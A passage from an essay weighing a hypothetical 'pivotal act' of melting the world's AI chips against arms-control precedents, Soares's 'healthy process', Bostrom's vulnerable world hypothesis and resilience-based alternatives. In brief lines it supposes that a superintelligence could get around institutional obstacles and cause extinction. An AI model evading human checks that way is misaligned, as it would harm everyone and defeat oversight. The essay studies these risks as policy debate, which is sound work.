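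Four cases are too few to establish a general rule. The smallpox campaign and the Montreal Protocol are also famous partly because they succeeded, so they may give too favourable an impression of worldwide prevention. A project can fail even under favourable political conditions, as WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria did. When it began in 1955, nobody wanted to preserve the disease, and governments agreed to the campaign and spent a great deal of money on it. But mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides, and in 1969 WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in the near term.

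### How AI differs from nuclear and biological weapons

In their follow-up conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared AI with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought that nuclear weapons had turned out surprisingly well by the standards of earlier history, because the great powers stopped fighting the largest wars they could wage. He credited much of this to incentives, since nobody gains from starting a worldwide nuclear war and the few great powers had no interest in letting more countries get the bomb.

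Ngo agreed that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful. Yudkowsky contrasted bombs with the growing wealth that AGI would bring, and Ngo replied that nuclear power does seem to produce wealth in many ways. Yudkowsky compared power stations to narrow AI, which can do only certain kinds of task. A country can earn more by building more of either, but neither becomes fatal to the world when its owner turns it up for more profit. This difference from AGI makes a ban on AGI harder to draw up than a ban on bombs. Governments could let countries keep their reactors because inspectors had a fairly clear idea of which materials and activities could lead to a weapon, but nobody knows exactly at what point a useful AI becomes fatal.

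Ngo was more hopeful about what governments could learn. He pointed out that people could plan much better for controlling nuclear weapons once they understood how uranium enrichment worked, and he expected the details of AI development to help in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that complicated things are not generally easier for governments to control, though he allowed that the small number of companies in the chip supply chain might help. MIRI's own draft treaty later gave Ngo some support, because it relies on the fact that training a leading AI takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can find and count. Yudkowsky's reply still applies to any future method that needs far fewer chips.

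The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to sponsor the treaty, went on to run a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The researcher Carl Shulman, who joined the conversation, said the great powers had left out verification because they did not care much about these weapons. He added that the convention permits "defensive" research, which he considers about as dangerous as offensive research. He thought verification of nuclear and chemical weapons had worked, and the record on chemical weapons mostly supports him. Under a 1993 treaty with inspections, countries had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes, by July 2023, though Syria used chemical weapons even after it joined.

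Shulman imagined an equivalent for AI in which governments sign a pleasant statement of safety principles that nobody enforces, then all build AGI dangerously without admitting it. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible. The Paris Call is much closer to the biological treaty than to the nuclear one. An agreement like that would barely affect anyone's life, but it would not end the acute risk period. If Shulman is right about why the biological treaty has no inspectors, governments will accept AI inspections only when they fear AI enough to give up some of the benefits they hope for.

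## Who shapes the future after the act, and if nobody acts

Governments that accept inspectors can later renegotiate the rules or withdraw. If a small team melted the world's AI chips, everyone else would have to rely on that team to give such choices back. Premise 5 of the argument for pure prevention is that the team would do so, and would leave all later decisions about society to other people. Yudkowsky does not advocate the act or claim that this premise is true. His colleague Nate Soares has come closest to defending the premise.

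### Power the operators do not use

Yudkowsky concedes that the machines could probably melt or threaten things besides GPUs. They would also have to search the whole surface of the Earth and identify what they found, so their owners could learn more about what every country had built than any intelligence service knows today.

Other governments could not ignore this, even if the machines touched only chips. A nuclear power deters attack because no enemy can be sure of destroying all its weapons first. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that better sensors, data processing and drones were already threatening to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. A team that could find and melt any object on land would threaten deterrence much more. Governments would remember this in every dispute with the team or its host country, and a government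 that expected to lose its missiles might be tempted to use them while it could.

Suppose the operators promise never to melt anything except GPUs, and keep the promise for fifty years. Whether other countries are free during that time depends on what freedom means. If it means that nobody interferes, they are as free as before, except that they lose their GPUs. But the political theorists Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit are associated with a "republican" view of liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as independence from arbitrary power. On this view, a servant with a kind master is not free, because the master could change his mind. Every country would be unfree in the same way, because the operators could break their promise.

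Most countries already live with nuclear powers that could destroy them, as a defender can point out. But the nuclear powers restrain one another, and a small country can ask one of them for protection against another. The operators would have no such rival, because the ban would keep anyone from building one.

The operators could destroy their machines and their AI after the act. Other governments would have to trust that no copy of the software survived, which would be hard to prove, and people could then start rebuilding the chips. Dividing control might work better. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties before it operates, and the operators could similarly give several governments a veto over their machines. This would limit the operators' power, but they would still have created a new international institution and chosen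 its first members.

### Choosing a "healthy process"

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares asks the people who end the immediate danger to pass the question of what comes next to "some healthy process". Somebody would first have to decide who takes part in that process and how it reaches decisions, which are the kind of rules a country sets in its constitution. Somebody would also have to control the machines during the deliberation.

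Even the rule for counting votes could determine whether advanced AI is allowed again. Suppose the 193 member countries of the United Nations vote on it. If each country has one vote, India and China together have about 1% of the votes. If votes follow population, they have about 35%, and the seven most populous countries have a majority. If the decision has to be unanimous, any one government can keep the ban in force forever. Operators with no opinion about how people should live would still have to pick a rule.

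They would also need a safety standard for lifting the ban, since Yudkowsky's fuller version lasts until somebody unlocks it. People with incurable diseases might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research, while others might insist on less than one in a million. Alignment researchers could estimate the risk, but they could not determine from their expertise how much of it everyone else should bear.

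Soares would answer that the operators can make these choices indirectly, by picking a way to choose a process instead of picking the process itself, so that their own opinions matter less at each step. Ideally, the outcome would then be the same no matter who started.

Choosing indirectly does help, as the US Constitution shows. The men who wrote it in 1787 did not settle the tax rates or marriage laws of later centuries. But they did give every state two senators, whatever its population. They also made this rule almost impossible to amend, and it still affects which laws pass.

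Soares's best reply is that the operators would not need to hurry, and many of the worst features of a founding come from haste. But waiting is worse for people who are already alive. Bostrom observes in a note that someone who cares a lot about them may count their deaths from ageing, which more advanced technology might prevent, as a continuing loss. Deliberating for a century favours future people over present ones, and somebody has to enforce the ban in the meantime.

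Finally, Soares wants the process to leave room for moral growth, so people could correct the founders' mistakes. But they could not be free to revise everything. If a simple majority could lift the ban at any time, one reckless vote might endanger everyone. The operators would probably want to protect the ban and whatever rules keep one faction from taking over the process.

The founders' own values would affect which rules they thought worth protecting. Soares writes that the researchers he has in mind take egalitarianism for granted, reject nationalism, and care about future minds, including those not made of carbon. Many people disagree with at least one of these positions. If the founders had to decide whether a conscious computer program could take part in the process, they might not notice that others consider this an open question. Soares himself already makes a judgement about constitutions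 when he rules out an immediate worldwide vote that would fix every aspect of the future, though he is probably right to rule it out.

Soares is right that avoiding lock-in differs from imposing an outcome. Founders who leave a society able to change its mind control it far less than founders who fix its values. But he does not show how the operators could avoid being founders altogether. Premise 5 is true only in the weaker sense that they could return most later decisions to other people, while having a large say in how those people would make them.

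One critic of alignment research would prefer no single founding process. This critic fears a future dominated by any one set of values, including the critic's own, and wants a concerted effort to keep AI systems from having open-ended ambitions, so that different values can keep competing. The critic agrees with the economist Robin Hanson that human values have changed mostly through a slow cultural process in which deliberate reasoning played a modest part. If so, a committee that reasons carefully for decades may be a poor substitute for that process. But the critic's plan also needs people with the authority to prevent ambitious AI everywhere, and somebody would have to choose them.

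### What AI companies are already changing

Advocates of a large pivotal act reasonably reply that leaving AI alone is not neutral either. Yudkowsky expects the owners of the big laboratories to reject any deliberate pivotal act, but to think it fine to keep making AI more powerful until it destroys the world, so long as nobody seems to be doing it on purpose. Even if that forecast is wrong, a few companies are changing how other people work and learn, mostly without asking them.

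Copyright offers the plainest evidence. AI companies train their models on enormous collections of writing, pictures and software, often without the permission of the people who made them. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, found in 2022 that the collections included his own work, and he helped bring the first lawsuits. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he reports that there are now 142 such cases in the United States. He represents plaintiffs in eight of them, so he is not a neutral observer, and the number of cases shows that many people object without establishing that they are right. In September 2026 the US government told a court that it supported treating AI training as fair use, a legal exception that allows use without permission.

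*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give people an illusion of control while eroding their actual control, that people who rely on them too much lose skills, and that marginalized groups bear the economic costs. These effects are harder to measure than lawsuits, but AI has certainly spread quickly. Epoch AI found a jump in mathematicians' use of AI during 2026, which shows that a profession can change its habits faster than most parliaments can pass a law.

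Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warned in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power, resources and decisions in an engineering elite. The operators in the GPU example would transfer power from one small technical group to another.

This evidence shows that society will not keep its present shape if nobody intervenes. It does not show that the companies are equivalent to the operators. The companies compete with one another and follow no common plan for society, so much of what they do is not social engineering. Authors can sue them, and legislatures can regulate them or break them up. People can refuse to use a chatbot, although they can't refuse to live in a job market where employers use one. People would have these remedies against the operators only if the operators allowed it.

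The counter-argument also supports much smaller measures. If the problem is that companies took authors' work without asking, a court can order them to pay. Only the danger of extinction could justify destroying every chip, so an advocate can't rely on the companies' other faults instead.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Critics of the act can say that it still matters morally who causes the harm. Operators who melted the chips would harm people, while someone who left the companies alone would allow harm. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn defended this view by arguing that if others could injure a person whenever they stood to gain more than he lost, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community.

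The distinction applies to harm that the operators would cause indirectly. Suppose a hurricane kills people because forecasters lost their AI model when the chips melted. The hurricane is the direct cause of death, like the ground in an example from Jeff McMahan. A person jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, an enemy snatches the net away, and the person dies. McMahan thinks the enemy did harm, because somebody else had provided the net and it needed no further effort from the enemy. By contrast, a client who stops an accountant from giving the client's money to a poor village only allows harm. The forecasters' chips are like the net, since they belong to other people who already rely on them. Philosophers classify such cases differently, but several who disagree with McMahan also think it matters whose resources the person took away.

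The distinction does not excuse everyone who stands by. Jonathan Bennett insisted that a person who could have prevented a harm is in a very different position from one who had nothing to do with it. If a team had an aligned AGI and let a rival destroy the world, it could not claim to have had nothing to do with the destruction. No team has an aligned AGI now, as Yudkowsky would agree.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't excuse the companies either. They build and release AI systems, so if those systems harm people, the companies help cause that harm. Only the people who could stop the companies and choose not to are merely allowing it. A critic who says the operators must not harm some people to benefit others should hold the companies to the same standard.

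Most people who accept the distinction also think that doing harm is sometimes right. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many philosophers think the bystander may do so. In Frances Kamm's version, there are five people on each track, and it seems clear that the bystander must leave the trolley alone. So to justify doing harm, someone needs to prevent considerably more harm than they do.

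If Yudkowsky's forecast is right, the operators would prevent far more harm than they caused. They would also have an excuse that the bystander in the trolley problem lacks. The person on the side track is safe unless the bystander acts, but the people harmed by the loss of the chips would otherwise have died with everyone else. If the danger is small, though, a hospital patient who depends on the chips is in the same position as the person on the side track. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore doesn't rule out the act, but it does mean the forecast needs stronger evidence.

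### A test for bias towards the present

People may also oppose a drastic change simply because they are used to things as they are. In one study, researchers asked two groups of California electricity customers to choose among much the same combinations of price and reliability. In the group that already had very reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

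*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes this study and offers a way to detect such a bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction, we can ask whether it would be good to change it in the other. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about the best. If they can't, they are probably biased towards the status quo. Bostrom and Ord were writing about making people more intelligent, but they thought the test could apply to many other proposals.

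Suppose someone objects to cutting the world's AI computing power by 10%. The test is whether they would also object to a 10% increase. Most AI companies and their customers would welcome an increase, so they aren't claiming that the present amount is ideal, and the test shows no bias. Someone who opposes both changes has more to explain, because the world had less than half as much AI computing power a year ago, and few people then thought it needed exactly today's amount.

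That person might point to the disruption that change causes. Bostrom and Ord accept this as a possible answer. Their example is the United States, which might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. Businesses and hospitals have adapted to the chips they have, so losing them would do more harm than never having had them.

The test is least useful for a change as large as melting every chip. Bostrom and Ord warn in a note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best amount. Someone could consistently think that the world has somewhat too much AI computing power and that having none would be much worse.

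They also propose a double reversal test, which takes into account the disruption that change causes. Applied to the chips, it might go like this. A rare mineral suddenly makes every AI chip run twice as fast, so governments switch off half of the chips to keep the world's total computing power the same. Years later the mineral runs out. Should they switch the idle chips back on? Anyone who would leave them off has a reason to want less computing power today. People who use AI and don't fear it would switch them on, while people who share Yudkowsky's fears would not, so the test shows their disagreement about the danger but doesn't settle it.

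The reversal tests assess only whether a change would have good results, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, so they don't address the objection that nobody asked the public. But Bostrom and Ord also help the advocates by distinguishing two meanings of "the status quo", the present state of affairs and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. With AI, these differ greatly. Someone who wants to leave the companies alone favours rapid change and can't also claim to be preserving society as it is.

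### Bostrom's price for prevention

Bostrom's later paper on vulnerable worlds makes a case for worldwide prevention that does not depend on premise 5. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, which are useful inventions, and some are grey, which are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless people build much stronger institutions to prevent it. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to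 be confident that it is false.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to eliminate one of the ingredients, much as the operators in the GPU example eliminate chips. They could ban glass and seize batteries, but people would hide some, and pieces of glass would lie around for years. Bostrom expects that the authorities would use paid informers, frequent police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions, and he calls this the optimistic scenario. AI chips are much rarer than glass, so a ban on them could be much less harsh until better software made ordinary computers dangerous.

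Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls requires states that can stop almost any individual from committing a forbidden act, and some way to make states cooperate when the stakes are extreme. In his example of how far the policing might have to go, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings for suspicious activity. He estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

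He also describes other dangers of such a system. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in it, there might be no other country left where people could see a different way of living. Even a system that governments built in advance but kept switched off would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

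Bostrom adds that, under his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. This is very close to a pivotal act, but he does not recommend it. He says his argument gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, though other considerations may outweigh it, and he leaves the overall judgement open.

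Hanson was unconvinced, writing in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that people who plan for very unlikely extremes make bad policy. His demand for data is reasonable where a danger grows gradually, but a black ball might arrive without an earlier trend. Other critics think intrusive surveillance could itself radicalise people into wanting to do harm.

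Bostrom acknowledges more openly than advocates of pure prevention that a world able to stop every attempt at a forbidden technology would be very different from ours. He asks whether it would be better than a devastated one. An advocate of melting all GPUs could ask the same question and drop the claim that the act leaves society's design alone.

### Resilience and reform

There are options besides melting the chips and letting the companies do as they please. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think there will be a limit to how fast it changes society, because people and organisations change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier form of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity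 and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the heads of AI companies who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation and therefore rely mainly on slowing AI down. They want many defences at once and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want safety to depend on restricting access to AI.

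Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Slowing change can provide valuable time, they write, but preserving the status quo for its own sake prevents useful progress. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they want to ask how regulators could make the trials faster and more efficient.

This approach addresses much of the complaint that companies are changing society without asking. Legislatures can rewrite copyright law, professions can decide how to use AI, and hospitals can prepare for failures of the systems they depend on. None of them needs to control the world's chips, and they can learn from one another's mistakes.

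Resilience can help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but it is much less help against the disaster Yudkowsky expects, because nobody would survive to recover. Kapoor and colleagues might reply that good defences make it harder for an AI to gain enough power to cause extinction, and that slow-moving institutions would obstruct an AI as they obstruct everyone else. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would get around such obstacles. If he is right, resilient institutions might delay the disaster but would not end the acute risk period.

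The reforms Kapoor and colleagues want would also deliberately change society. Popper would have called them piecemeal engineering, since people could try a new rule for drug trials in one country, see whether patients were better off, and repeal it if they were not.
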